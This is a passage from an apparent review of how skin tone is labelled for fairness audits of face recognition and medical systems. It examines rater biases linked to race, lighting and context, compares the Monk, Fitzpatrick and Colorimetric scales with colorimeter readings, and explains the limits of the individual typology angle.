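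To test it, the researchers showed the faces to 46 students for 140 milliseconds, which was too short for them to look directly at either face, and to another 41 for 2.5 seconds. They reported that the bias appeared only after the longer exposure. The table gives the number of answers of each kind.

| Faces shown | Face judged darker | 140 milliseconds | 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally light | Black | 215 | 212 |
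| Equally light | White | 240 | 209 |
| Black face slightly lighter | Black (wrong) | 46 | 12 |
| Black face slightly darker | White (wrong) | 23 | 19 |

These numbers do not support the conclusion well. With equally light faces and plenty of time, students showed almost no bias, choosing the Black face 212 times and the White face 209 times. The illusion is clearest in the short condition, where students wrongly judged the Black face darker twice as often as they made the opposite mistake. The researchers relied on a different pattern in the long condition, in which students more often judged the faces equal when the Black one was slightly lighter than when it was slightly darker. That difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), so the role of eye movements remains uncertain.

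Most of this research uses a single pair of faces, but Chang, Cheang and So (2018), in *Contextual Effects in Face Lightness Perception Are Not Expertise-Dependent*, used nine photographs, three each of Black, White and Chinese people, with the same average luminance and contrast. They asked 23 Chinese and 23 White participants to adjust one face to match another. When the reference face was Black, participants made the other face about 16% too dim on average, but they showed no clear average error when it was White or Chinese. The bias is much larger than in the first of the 2006 experiments, where the 2.9-step adjustment was about 4% or 5% in luminance. With three photographs per race, features of those particular faces may explain part of the bias.

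An experiment that changes only what people know about a face avoids this problem. Survey participants rated the skin colour of a person in a photograph, who was given either a distinctively Hispanic name or a name that was not. A significant share of people rated the person in the same photograph as darker when the name was Hispanic, and names affected ratings of men more than ratings of women. Auditors can easily prevent this bias by hiding names and captions from raters, but they cannot hide the face as well, because that would remove most of the skin to be rated.

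The illusion does not seem to require prejudice. Firestone and Scholl note that Levin and Banaji found no correlation between the illusion's strength and participants' attitudes to race. Laeng and colleagues gave 42 of their students a test of implicit attitudes, and the scores did not predict the students' pupillary responses to the faces. Auditors therefore probably cannot solve the problem by selecting fair-minded raters.

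### Lips, smiles and neighbouring faces

Features that have little to do with race can also affect how light skin looks. Cook and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Kobayashi and colleagues in which redder lips made facial skin look lighter and darker lips made it look darker. The effect of darker lips is called assimilation, in which an area looks more like its surroundings than it is. The opposite effect is contrast, in which a dark area makes its neighbour look lighter. Lipstick could therefore change a person's label in either direction, depending on its colour. This would be a particular problem for an audit that compares women with men, because more women wear makeup.

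In four studies, Song, Vonasch and colleagues (2012) found that people judged smiling faces to be brighter than frowning ones. They think the everyday metaphor in their paper's title, *Brighten Up*, may explain the effect. A smile can also show the teeth and change the shadows on the cheeks, so the cause may be partly in the image. Either way, raters might give the same person a lighter shade in a smiling portrait than in a police photograph.

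Psychologists in Australia tested how neighbouring faces affected 32 students' judgements of a face. Most of the students were probably White. Each display showed computer-generated heads under the same light, with one face in the middle of a group of Black or White faces. The middle face was one of five blends, from entirely Black to entirely White. The students saw each display for three seconds, then rated the middle face on a slider. In separate rounds, they judged how light its skin was and how typically Black or White it looked.

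The effect was strongest for the half-and-half blend. On a scale of 0 to 100 on which higher numbers mean lighter skin, participants rated it 58 on average among Black faces and 50 among White ones. This contrast effect is large relative to the differences between participants (Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations, was 0.91). However, three of the five blends showed no significant effect on lightness, and the average difference across all five was only about three points.

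Judgements of race shifted in the opposite direction. The half-and-half face was rated more typically White among White faces (62) than among Black faces (55). Being surrounded by White faces therefore made it seem both Whiter and darker. If judgements of tone followed judgements of race, it should have seemed lighter.

A rater who sees a grid of faces may thus choose different shades from one who sees them one at a time. The heads in this experiment overlapped, though, and a grid with wide gaps might have less effect. The background of a single portrait can also affect how people see skin. More recently, Batres and Russell found in *Perceived skin evenness is influenced by background color and hair color* that the skin of the same faces looked more even against a black background than against a skin-coloured one. They measured evenness, so it is unclear whether the background would also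 change which shade a rater chooses.

### Who the rater is

Cook and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Campbell and colleagues, who found that raters' gender and ethnicity influenced the skin tones they chose for faces, both on scales that describe skin in words and on colour palettes. Replacing words with colours therefore does not remove this influence.

This can be consistent with Laeng's and Chang's results, in which the bias was similar across ethnic groups, because they asked a different question. Suppose one group of raters sees every face as one shade darker than another group does. The difference between the groups would show up in every label they chose from a palette, but it would disappear when they compared or matched two faces, because both faces would shift equally. Laeng's and Chang's results are therefore some evidence that different groups share the illusion, but they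 do not establish that those groups would assign the same shades.

### Marking a range instead of a shade

The experiments so far mostly tested brightness judgements rather than the labelling task that auditors use. Barrett and colleagues studied that task with 165 raters in the United States. They varied the scale (Fitzpatrick or Monk), its order (light to dark or dark to light) and the images (faces or patches of skin), which made eight conditions. After a tutorial, each rater marked their own skin tone and then labelled six images in one condition.

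Instead of having to choose one swatch, raters marked a lower and an upper limit on a continuous line, with the swatches spaced evenly below it as a guide. This separates disagreement between raters from each rater's own uncertainty, which a single answer combines. If two raters mark 0.30 to 0.35 and 0.60 to 0.65, they disagree even though both are confident. If both mark 0.30 to 0.65, they agree but are uncertain. Barrett and colleagues measured disagreement by how much the limits varied between raters, and individual uncertainty by the width of each range.

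| What varied | Agreement between raters | Individual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Face or skin patch | Higher for faces (p = 0.0015 and 0.0029 for the two limits) | No significant overall effect |
| Order of the scale | No significant effect | Lower with dark first (p = 0.029) |
| Fitzpatrick or Monk | No significant effect | Depended on the type of image (p = 0.010) |

The finding about faces has the strongest statistical support. Each analysis tested three factors and three pairs of factors. If none had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one of the six tests would give a p-value below 0.05. A strict correction for this requires a p-value below about 0.008. Both results for faces meet that threshold, but the results for order and for scale and image type do not.

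Barrett and colleagues suspect that seeing a face leads raters to rely on race, which could make their labels more consistent but less accurate. Suppose a person's skin is shade 5, but raters place the person in a group whose typical shade they believe is 8. Raters who judge only the visible skin give labels that average 5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 shades. If they instead give equal weight to the skin they see and the shade they expect, the standard deviation halves to 0.75, but the average rises to 6.5, which is 1.5 shades too high. The error would be greatest for people whose skin is unusually light or dark for their group. Auditors most need correct labels for these people if they want to separate the effects of skin tone from those of race.

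The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two sets of images differed in more than whether a face was visible. The 12 faces came from a collection of portraits, and the 11 skin images came from medical pictures of skin disease. Diseased skin can be red, patchy or discoloured, so raters may disagree more about its normal tone. A face also provides clues to the lighting, such as the whites of the eyes, which could improve both agreement and accuracy. A better test would use each photograph twice, once complete and once cropped to the cheek, and compare both sets of labels with instrument readings.

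The effect of order also has several possible explanations. Raters always set the lower limit first, and most of them had light skin. Barrett and colleagues suggest that starting from the dark end may have made the first limit easier to place, because those shades contrasted more clearly for these raters. They also suggest that an unfamiliar order may have made people think harder. Asking half the raters to set the upper limit first would help separate these explanations. The benefit did not appear for skin patches on the Fitzpatrick scale. A narrower range means only that a rater is more confident, and without reference labels from experts or instruments, there is no way to tell whether dark-first labels were more accurate.

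The experiment found no difference in rater agreement between Fitzpatrick and Monk, which suggests that changing the colours under a continuous scale has little effect on agreement. It did not test what happens when people must choose one of six types or ten shades, because raters could place their limits anywhere on the line, including between swatches.

The raters' own skin tone had no significant effect on their labels, but the sample was poorly suited to detecting one. Barrett and colleagues recruited 153 people through a crowdwork site, 84% of them White, and then added 12 from their own networks to make the group more diverse, but the final sample was still 78% White. Only about 11 raters were Black, or one or two in each condition. Raters with darker skin tended slightly to choose darker labels. This tendency was strongest for skin patches on the Monk scale, where the R² of 0.10 corresponds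 to a correlation of about 0.3. An effect of that size would matter if it were real, and a study with many more dark-skinned raters could test whether it is.

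## Ratings compared with measured skin colour

The experiments described so far compared faces with one another or with grey patches, so they could not show how far a rater's label was from the colour of a real person's skin. Cook and colleagues measured skin colour with an instrument and compared the readings with the labels that 1,747 people gave themselves and that 1,523 people gave to strangers in photographs. The US Department of Homeland Security, which tests face recognition systems, paid for the research and employs one of the researchers. The team also used the research to introduce its own palette, the Colorimetric scale, so it had a stake in how the scales compared.

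### Reading colour from skin

The instrument was a colorimeter, a hand-held sensor that sits against the skin. It lights a patch of 7 square millimetres with two white LEDs and records the colour, which the researchers converted to L*, a* and b* values. Because the device supplies its own light, room lighting affects its readings much less than it affects photographs. Staff recalibrated it against a white plate twice a day. They took four readings from each volunteer, one on each hand and one over each cheekbone. They did not clean the skin first, so makeup may have affected some facial readings.

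Cook and colleagues first used ΔE, the distance between two colours, to compare the two sides of the same person. If the right cheek's L*, a* and b* are (50, 14, 16) and the left cheek's are (52, 12, 18), each value differs by 2 and ΔE is √12, or about 3.5. The average difference they found was also 3.5 for faces, and it was 3.3 for hands. They took 3.5 as a benchmark for the smallest error to expect from a rater, reasoning that people are unlikely to do better than a calibrated instrument does on two sides of one face. A rater could still have a smaller error, because a colour halfway between the two cheeks would be less than 2 units from each.

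Borek, Limbocker and Monk (2026), in *Validation of Skin Tone Test Charts with Real Human Data*, treat a colour difference of about 1 as barely noticeable and anything above 5 as clearly visible. They use a newer formula that weights the components of colour unequally, so their numbers are only roughly comparable with Cook and colleagues'.

### Building the Colorimetric scale

The palette started from 2,517 facial readings that the laboratory had collected in earlier studies. Cook and colleagues fitted two curves to these readings, which give the typical hue and chromaticity of skin at each lightness:

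$$\widehat{\text{hue}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L^* + \beta_2 L^{*2} \qquad \widehat{\text{chromaticity}} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 L^* + \gamma_2 L^{*2}$$

They then chose ten evenly spaced values of L* from 70 down to 20, about 5.6 units apart, and read the hue and chromaticity for each value off the curves. These determine the other two coordinates, since a* is the chromaticity times the cosine of the hue angle and b* is the chromaticity times the sine of that angle.

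The method used to build the scale is public, unlike the one behind the Monk palette, and each step changes lightness by the same amount. But all ten shades lie on a single line through the range of real skin colours, so someone whose skin is much pinker or yellower than is typical for its lightness will find no good match.

The line also extends slightly beyond the measured range of skin colour. Measured L* ranged from 23 to 66 in slides from the same laboratory (Sirotin, 2022), and from about 30 to 70 among the volunteers who rated themselves in the later study. Shade 10, at L* 20, is darker than anyone in either group. The Monk palette has the same problem to a greater degree.

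### People rating their own skin

In the first study, volunteers used a tablet to choose the swatch that best matched their own skin. Because they could look at their skin directly, their ratings did not depend on a camera. The researchers randomised the order of the two palettes and the background, which was white for 877 people and grey for 870. The Fitzpatrick questions came last. The researchers then compared the labels with readings from the volunteers' hands.

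They used a regression to estimate how the labels changed with measured lightness, with other influences, such as race and background colour, held constant. On the Monk scale, the label fell by 0.136 shades for each extra unit of L*, so one shade corresponded to about 7.4 units (1/0.136). The first and last two rows of the table come from the published results, and the other two are calculations from the regression.

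| | Fitzpatrick | Monk | Colorimetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* units per step | 14.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Steps covered by the volunteers' 40-unit range | 2.7 of 5 | 5.4 of 9 | 8.1 of 9 |
| Remaining variation that lightness explains | 9% | 23% | 29% |
| White volunteers' lighter self-rating, in steps | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The same difference, in L* | 4.7 | 8.6 | 6.0 |

Cook and colleagues call the Colorimetric scale the most sensitive because its labels change fastest with lightness. That alone is weak evidence that the scale is better, because multiplying every Monk label by 1.5 would make the Monk scale equally sensitive without adding information. The third row avoids this problem by comparing the variation in labels that follows lightness with the variation the model doesn't explain. On this measure, the Colorimetric scale still comes first, modestly ahead of Monk, and both palettes are far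 ahead of Fitzpatrick.

In *Are you represented?*, a 2026 preprint on 87 volunteers, the Fitzpatrick questionnaire also correlated poorly with readings from a spectrophotometer, a more elaborate colour-measuring instrument. But Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, found a strong correlation of −0.88 between self-reported type and colorimeter readings in 52 people in Canada. They had sought out people with very light and very dark skin, and they accepted answers halfway between two types. Both choices would tend to strengthen the correlation, so the result doesn't show that the scale works well in ordinary samples.

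#### Colour error

Cook and colleagues also reported how much each swatch differed in colour from the skin of the people who chose it. They averaged the readings of everyone who chose each swatch, then calculated ΔE between that average and the swatch. Individual errors can cancel out in this calculation. If two people with L* values of 40 and 60 both choose a swatch at 50, the calculated error in lightness is zero, although each person is 10 units from the swatch.

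On the white background, the error was below 15 for all the Colorimetric swatches except the lightest and the darkest of the ten. Only Monk shades 6, 7 and 9 had errors below 15 on both backgrounds. Black volunteers matched the Monk colours more closely than other groups did, while the Colorimetric errors were similar for every group.

Large errors were almost unavoidable at the light end of the Monk palette. Its lightest swatch has an L* of about 94, while the lightest volunteer had about 70, so any rater who chose that swatch was off by at least 24. The Colorimetric colours, by contrast, came from the same laboratory's readings of earlier volunteers. The comparison confirms that the lighter Monk swatches do not match instrument readings of skin, which is a drawback for engineers, but it shows little about how carefully people use either palette.

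Cook and colleagues also had to use the flat Monk swatches, and volunteers might have chosen differently if they had seen the orbs that Google recommends for rating. The team did not calibrate the tablet screens either. The calculation uses each swatch's official colour, so a screen that displayed every swatch too brightly would have introduced an error in both palettes' results that did not come from the raters.

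#### Background and race

Volunteers chose lighter swatches against a white background, by 1.1 steps on the Colorimetric palette and 0.7 steps on Monk (5.5 and 5.2 units of L*). A swatch looks darker against white, so people choose a lighter one to match their skin. This is the contrast effect from the earlier experiments. The testing site made a further difference of nearly 3 units, perhaps because of the room lighting. An auditor can give every rater the same background but has little control over the rooms where remote raters work.

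Contrast may also explain why the background changed which palette many volunteers preferred. Cook and colleagues suggest that the pale Monk swatches are easier to tell apart on a white background. Their model of these preferences includes skin lightness and background but leaves out race, because adding it did not improve the model enough.

At the same measured skin lightness, White volunteers rated themselves 1.2 shades lighter than Black volunteers did on both palettes. Asian and Hispanic volunteers rated themselves much as Black volunteers did.

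Race biased the ratings by the same number of steps on both palettes. The bias is smaller on the Colorimetric scale only after conversion to L*, because each step on that scale covers fewer L* units. The conversion is reasonable for comparing the influence of race and lightness on the label, but the smaller figure does not mean that raters disregard race when they use the Colorimetric scale. The paper's original title included the phrase "reduced perceptual bias", while the title of the 2025 journal version, as Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues list it, mentions only improved accuracy.

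Errors in the readings may explain part of the race difference. Suppose the average lightness of two groups differs by 20 units, and 90% of the variation in readings within each group is real. If one person from each group has the same reading, the person from the lighter group will on average actually be 2 units lighter, because a reading that is unusual for a group is more likely to contain an error. A gap of this size would explain perhaps a quarter to a third of the differences on the two palettes. The effect could be larger if people were thinking of their faces while the researchers measured their hands.

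### Eight faces, three cameras

The second study is closer to what auditors do. Cook and colleagues chose eight people from an earlier data collection, four Black and four White, half of them women, from the lightest and darkest ends of each group. They used three pictures of each person, taken on the same day with different cameras, for a total of 24. Every rater saw one picture of each person, from a randomly chosen camera, beside either the Monk or the Colorimetric palette on a grey background. Raters were asked which palette item best matched "the complexion of the individual pictured below". About 250 people rated each picture on each scale.

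Two of the White subjects had about the same measured lightness as two of the Black subjects, but raters labelled the Black subjects darker, whichever camera took the picture. The table gives the estimated size of this effect and two others, in steps of each scale and as the equivalent change in L*.

| Difference in the label | Colorimetric, steps | Colorimetric, L* | Monk, steps | Monk, L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
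| White subject lighter than Black subject | 2.2 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 17.6 |
| Black rater's label lighter than White rater's | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Camera D's picture lighter than camera E's | 0.9 | 5.7 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

According to the first row, a White person with a measured L* of 45 would get the same Colorimetric label as a Black person with an L* of about 58. On that scale, the average label was below 4 for every picture of a White subject and above 4 for every picture of a Black subject. The Monk labels divided in the same way at about 5. An auditor who split the Monk labels there to group these eight people by skin tone would have separated them perfectly by race.

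Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all did this. The photographs do not seem to explain it either, because the lightness of the faces in them did not divide by race as the labels did.

The camera results are much more favourable to human raters. The same faces were about 23 units darker in camera E's pictures than in camera D's, yet the labels moved by only 5 to 6 units. Raters therefore corrected for about three quarters of the difference between the cameras, presumably by using other clues to the exposure. This agrees with how Google's raters handled badly lit pictures, and here an instrument reading supports the finding. But the correction was incomplete, and changing the camera still moved the label by almost a whole step on the Colorimetric scale.

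Raters were highly consistent with one another on both scales. The ICC on the Colorimetric scale was 0.90 for camera B, 0.92 for D and 0.92 for E, and on the Monk scale it was 0.81, 0.87 and 0.89. The higher ICCs on the Colorimetric scale cannot come from more varied faces, because both sets of raters judged the same eight people. The race effect probably raised all six ICCs, because it moved the labels of the Black and White subjects further apart.

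### What eight people can establish

Cook and colleagues had 1,523 raters but only eight subjects. Their regression describes each subject by lightness, hue, chromaticity, race and gender. With the intercept, that makes six parameters to fit the average labels of eight people. They found almost no unexplained difference between subjects, but a model this flexible would be expected to produce that result even if it were wrong.

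The estimated race effect is 2.2 steps, with a standard error of 0.07. This standard error covers only these raters' opinions of these eight faces, so it cannot be the uncertainty for Black and White people in general. The most direct evidence comes from the two pairs with matching lightness. If race were irrelevant, the Black subject would still be rated darker in both pairs a quarter of the time.

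The gaps within the pairs are too large and consistent to be rating noise. Something other than measured lightness made these people look different. With so few faces, it could partly be hair, lip colour or a small patch of cheek that did not represent the whole face. The imperfect readings discussed above might account for about another 2 units.

Experiments that controlled the faces more tightly found smaller effects. Levin and Banaji's first experiment found an effect equivalent to about one unit of L*. Chang and colleagues found a 16% error in brightness, which would be about 4 units for skin of medium lightness. The 13 to 18 units here are several times larger. Expectations may have more influence when raters choose a shade for a person than when they adjust one picture to match another, in which case the larger figure would be the relevant one for auditors. Alternatively, these eight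 people may have been unusual. Repeating the study with a hundred subjects, matched in pairs for lightness and hue, would help considerably in deciding between these explanations.

The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. The direction agrees with the self-ratings, which came from 1,747 people instead of eight, and with most of the earlier experiments. The uncalibrated screens cannot have caused the effect, because raters used the same tablets for Black and White subjects. The team's interest in its own palette gave it no reason to favour this result, because the effect appeared on that palette too.

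### The dispute over diverse raters

Schumann and colleagues advise auditors to collect ten ratings per image from at least five regions. Cook and colleagues object that raters of every race shared the same bias, and that it was still strong with about 250 diverse raters per picture. A simple model of the average label clarifies what is at issue:

$$\bar{r} = t + s + \bar{g} + \bar{e}$$

Here t is the correct label, s is an error that all raters make about this face, ḡ is the average of the tendencies that differ between groups of raters, and ē is the average of the raters' individual errors. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 shades, ē has a standard deviation of about 0.28 with ten raters and 0.06 with 250. Using raters from several groups keeps ḡ from depending on one group's tendencies. Neither adding raters nor mixing groups changes s.

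In the photograph study, the group term was small: Black and White raters differed by about 0.3 steps. The shared term was large, at least for these subjects, since the labels of Black and White people with equal skin lightness differed by about 2 steps. On this evidence, recruiting a more diverse panel would correct the group term but not the larger shared term.

Schumann and colleagues recommended diverse raters to balance differences between regions. They did not claim that diversity removes a bias about the race of the person pictured, and their study could not have detected such a bias if Monk and the raters shared it. If they all saw a Black person's skin as darker than an instrument would measure it, their labels would agree and appear accurate. The study reported no instrument readings of its 19 models that could have revealed the error.

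Whether s is an error depends on whether t is the perceived or the measured tone. If people everywhere see a man's skin as darker than it measures, the darker label is right for Schumann and colleagues' purpose but wrong for Cook and colleagues'. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, co-written by Monk, which found that perceived skin colour can differ substantially from measured colour.

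The case for measuring skin tone is strongest when the failure occurs in the camera. Sirotin reported that measured skin tone affected results in 85 of the 158 combinations of camera and matching software in the laboratory's face recognition tests. Scores for matching two pictures of the same person were more closely related to skin tone than to race. If raters' labels strongly reflect race, an auditor who relied on them could fail to separate the effect of skin tone from that of race.

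Cook and colleagues' raters may have done worse than trained raters would. They were volunteers who got a one-sentence instruction, whereas Google trained its raters, using examples of people of different ethnicities to help them separate skin tone from race. Nobody has yet published a test of whether such training shrinks the race effect. That test would need both trained raters and subjects with instrument readings, and each team had only one of the two.

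### Patients at a cancer hospital

Dermatologists have since collected both ratings and colour readings from the same patients. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, Weir and colleagues had two raters judge 64 patients in person and measured 47 of them with a colorimeter. They took three readings at each of 11 places on the body, from the forehead to the sole of the foot. Repeated readings of the same spot were nearly identical, with an ICC of 0.98.

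Weir and colleagues plotted 501 patches of skin by lightness and yellowness and tested how well each scale's labels divided them into groups. The Davies-Bouldin index compares the spread of colours within groups with the distance between the groups' centres, so lower is better. It was 2.7 for Monk, 7.6 for the Pantone guide and 10.6 for Fitzpatrick. All three scales scored close to 0 on a second measure, where 1 means clear separation and 0 means that a typical patch is about as close to a neighbouring group as to its own.

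The ranking is somewhat unfair to the Fitzpatrick scale because each patient had one Fitzpatrick type for all 11 places, based on how they said they reacted to the sun, while raters chose a Monk shade for each place separately. A person's forearm and abdomen can differ a lot in colour, so one label cannot describe both accurately. The low scores on the second measure are more informative, because the colours behind neighbouring Monk labels overlapped heavily even though the raters looked at real skin under standardised lighting and agreed well with each other.

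When a rater worked from photographs, the labels were 0.70 shades too light if the photographs were taken under white light, but 0.15 shades too dark if they were taken under cross-polarised light, which removes glare from the surface of the skin. In a large photographic dataset, a change in lighting equipment could therefore affect the labels more than a change of raters.

The team also ran a melanoma detector on 587 pictures of marks that doctors considered harmless, and compared its risk scores across skin tones. The scores differed more between Monk shades than between Fitzpatrick types, which Weir and colleagues take as a sign that the Monk scale is better at revealing unequal performance. Some of this apparent advantage is probably due to chance, because they measured the differences with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which tends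 to be bigger when groups are small. Each Fitzpatrick type had at least 91 pictures, but Monk shade 9 had only 11. Even if skin tone made no difference to the scores, the statistic would average about 0.27 between shade 9 and shade 3, which had 131 pictures, and about 0.13 between two Fitzpatrick types.

Weir and colleagues recorded the patients' race but did not report whether it affected the Monk labels when measured colour was equal, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the race effect. Other researchers can check for the effect in Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset*, which contains 4,879 close-up skin images with the ratings and colorimeter readings, under a licence that allows reuse with credit. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) used the dataset to train software that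 estimates skin tone.

### When instruments disagree

Instruments that measure skin colour can give consistent readings that are wrong. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues used two commercial devices, the Delfin SkinColorCatch and the Nix Spectro 2, on the foreheads of their 52 participants. Each device's repeated readings agreed almost perfectly, with ICCs of 0.99 and 0.97. But the two devices' readings of the same forehead differed by an average of 14.9 ΔE units. That is more than four times Cook and colleagues' 3.5-unit benchmark, and about equal to the error of 15 that separated the better swatches from the worse ones in their study.

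The Nix gave a darker reading than the Delfin for every participant. In the most extreme case, it put someone who reported having the lightest Fitzpatrick type in the range for the darkest. This difference could determine whether a study meets draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require at least 12.5% of participants in pulse oximeter tests to have very dark skin, defined as an individual typology angle below −50 degrees. Two of the 52 participants (4%) qualified by the Delfin's readings, and nine (17%) by the Nix's.

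The devices ranked people in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 for lightness. Conclusions that depend on differences between people are therefore much safer than conclusions that depend on exact colours. Cook and colleagues' race effect depends on differences between people, and they measured all the subjects with one model of colorimeter. A different device might have shifted every reading without bringing the Black and White subjects' labels together. The colour errors of individual swatches and the shades in the Colorimetric scale depend on the exact readings. A laboratory that built the same palette from Nix readings would probably get noticeably different shades. Cook and colleagues checked that their readings agreed with earlier published ones, which makes a large fault in their device less likely.

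### The Colorimetric scale since 2024

Later studies have cited the Colorimetric scale more often than they have used it. Weir and colleagues tested the Fitzpatrick, Monk and Pantone scales against a colorimeter, and *Are you represented?* covered the same three scales. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues tested Fitzpatrick and Pantone against two instruments. *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity*, a 2026 paper in the British Journal of Dermatology, compared Monk and two older scales against two instruments. None of the four studies included the Colorimetric scale, so the evidence that raters do better with it still comes from the laboratory that designed it.

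The criticism of the Monk colours has gained more support than the proposed replacement. Imatest, a company that makes test charts for cameras, compared the Monk shades with real skin and found them limited. Its product page, *Diverse Skin Tone Face Targets (Set of 10)*, lists charts based on what Imatest calls a revised Monk scale. Borek and Limbocker of Imatest then worked with Monk to make another set of charts. They photographed ten people whose skin roughly spanned the scale and adjusted the prints to match each person's skin, so the charts reproduce real skin rather than the palette's official colours.

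Official bodies and researchers have mostly kept using the Monk scale. The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 named it for evaluating pulse oximeters, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which says Monk co-wrote the guidance. The draft also sets its threshold for very dark skin by instrument, so it calls for both ratings and measurements. In computer vision, raters used the Monk scale to label all 42,313 images in the 2026 dataset *Skin Tone in the Wild*. Most of the darker-skinned people in the dataset come from two existing collections, one of which, CASIA Face Africa, consists of African faces. The dataset has no instrument readings, so nobody can check whether raters gave people from that collection darker labels than measurements of their skin would support.

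## Colour read from pixels and labels from trained classifiers

Because instruments need the person present and a person's race influences the labels raters give, many researchers let software assign the labels. Some programs apply a fixed formula to the colour of the skin pixels, which takes no account of race but cannot distinguish dark skin from skin in dim light. Others are classifiers trained on images that people have labelled. They handle lighting much better but may also learn the raters' biases.

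### The individual typology angle

Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026), in *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, reviewed earlier ways of measuring skin type and found that researchers had used the individual typology angle (ITA) more than any other. It comes from lightness (L*) and the yellow-blue value (b*):

$$\text{ITA} = \frac{180}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)$$

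For example, light skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has a ratio (L* − 50)/b* of 15/15, or 1, which gives an angle of 45 degrees. Dark skin with L* = 35 and b* = 12 has a ratio of −15/12, or −1.25, which gives an angle of about −51 degrees. Researchers usually call skin very light above 55 degrees, light from 41 to 55, intermediate from 28 to 41, tan from 10 to 28, brown from −30 to 10, and dark below −30.

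The ITA formula leaves out a*, the red-green value. Two people with L* = 60 and b* = 16 both have an ITA of 32 degrees, even if a* is 8 for one and 16 for the other. Their colours differ by a ΔE of 8, which is easy to see. According to *Beyond Skin Tone*, the angle's inventors designed it to follow how Caucasian skin tans, and they acknowledged that other populations would need a* as well. An auditor who sorts people by ITA alone therefore cannot tell whether a system fails more often on redder skin.

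Added yellowness also makes light skin measure as darker and dark skin measure as lighter. If warm light raises b* from 15 to 25 in the light example, the angle falls from 45 to 31 degrees. If it raises b* from 12 to 20 in the dark example, the angle rises from −51 to −37 degrees.

Dim light can cause larger errors. Halving the light on skin with L* = 60 and b* = 18 lowers these values to about 44 and 14, so ITA drops from 29 to −22 degrees and the label changes from intermediate to brown. The same loss of light lowers the dark example's ITA from −51 to about −70 degrees, which leaves it in the dark category. ITA changes fastest when L* is near 50, in the middle of the range for human skin.

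Alipour and colleagues tested the individual typology angle (ITA) on 920 patches of healthy skin cut from clinical photographs taken in uncontrolled light. Dermatologists had given each patient a Fitzpatrick type. The usual ITA bands matched that type for 22.9% of the patches, while labelling every patch type II would have been right for 51.3%. The average angle was 49 degrees for type I and 44 degrees for type IV, although the bands place type IV between 10 and 28 degrees. The formula classified a type V patch in bright light as type I, and a type I patch in shadow as type V.

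Some of this disagreement arises because Fitzpatrick types describe how skin reacts to the sun, which even a perfect colour reading could miss. Alipour and colleagues also conclude that lighting disturbs ITA most for dark skin, but their data cannot establish this because they had only 12 patches of type V and three of type VI, all three from a single photograph. The dimming example above suggests the opposite.

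Even contact instruments can give very different angles. The two that Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues compared differed by an average of 36 degrees on the same foreheads, enough to move many people across two categories. Their readings also agreed much less on redness than on lightness, with a correlation of only 0.36 for redness (a*).

### Lightness in photographs and on the skin

In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), Howard, Sirotin and colleagues measured how closely skin colour in photographs matches the colour of real skin. In May 2019, they photographed 181 Black and 164 White volunteers with nine cameras and took colorimeter readings from both cheeks. They also had photographs of the same people from visits over the previous one to five years. Software selected the skin pixels in each face, averaged their colour and converted it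 to L*.

Each volunteer had about 18 photographs, not counting a high-quality portrait that the researchers analysed separately. Across those photographs, the same person's L* varied by 38 units on average for Black volunteers and 39 for White volunteers. All the pictures came from one building with standard office lighting, so photographs from the web would probably vary more.

Howard and colleagues stress that this range is three times the 13-unit gap between the average lightness of the two groups. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a range across 18 photographs depends on the two most extreme ones. If a person's values follow a bell curve, two photographs picked at random would typically differ by about 12 units. That is still nearly as large as the gap between the groups, and more than two steps on the Colorimetric scale. Raters are less affected by such differences because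 they partly correct for the camera.

The next table gives the correlation between lightness in the photographs and the colorimeter readings. The last column is a rough estimate of what each correlation would be within one racial group, assuming the errors stay the same size.

| Photographs | Correlation with colorimeter | Estimate within one group |
|---|---|---|
| Various cameras and days | 0.45 | 0.26 |
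| Various cameras on one day, adjusted for each camera | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| One camera, adjusted for the grey background | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The correlations in the middle column are higher because the sample combines two groups with very different skin tones. An auditor comparing lighter-skinned and darker-skinned Black people would have to rely on values closer to those in the last column.

### What a grey reference repairs

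The adjustment for each camera subtracts that camera's average face lightness (L*) and adds the average for all cameras. Suppose faces average L* = 60 on camera A, 45 on camera B, and 52.5 overall. A face that reads 65 on camera A and 50 on camera B becomes 57.5 on both. The adjustment worked because every camera photographed much the same people. If one phone were popular in Ghana and another in Finland, subtracting each phone's average would remove real differences in skin tone.

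For the third row of the table, a trained operator photographed everyone with the same webcam against a neutral grey background. The background's true lightness is constant, so if it measures 10 units too light in one picture, the software can darken the face by 10 units. A grey card held beside the face allows the same correction and also reveals coloured light. Neutral grey has a* and b* values of zero, so if the card measures b* = 8, the picture is too yellow.

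A card cannot correct every colour error. If a hat shades the face but not the card, the correction will be too small, and neither controlled lighting nor a card removes makeup. Two surfaces that look identical to a person can also come out as different colours in a photograph. Wueller, Parulski and Hofmann-Sievert explain in *ISO TC42 process for the selection of representative skin tones* that most cameras' sensitivities to light do not match human colour vision, so testing a camera properly requires samples that reflect light as real skin does.

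Photographs from the web usually contain no grey card, and the auditor rarely knows which camera took them, what the lighting was, or whether anyone edited them. A white shirt or wall is a poor substitute because its true colour is unknown. Howard and colleagues therefore advise against reading skin tone from images scraped from the web. Audits of image generators face the same problem when they read tone from pixels, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* did.

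### Fitzpatrick type, race and measured tone

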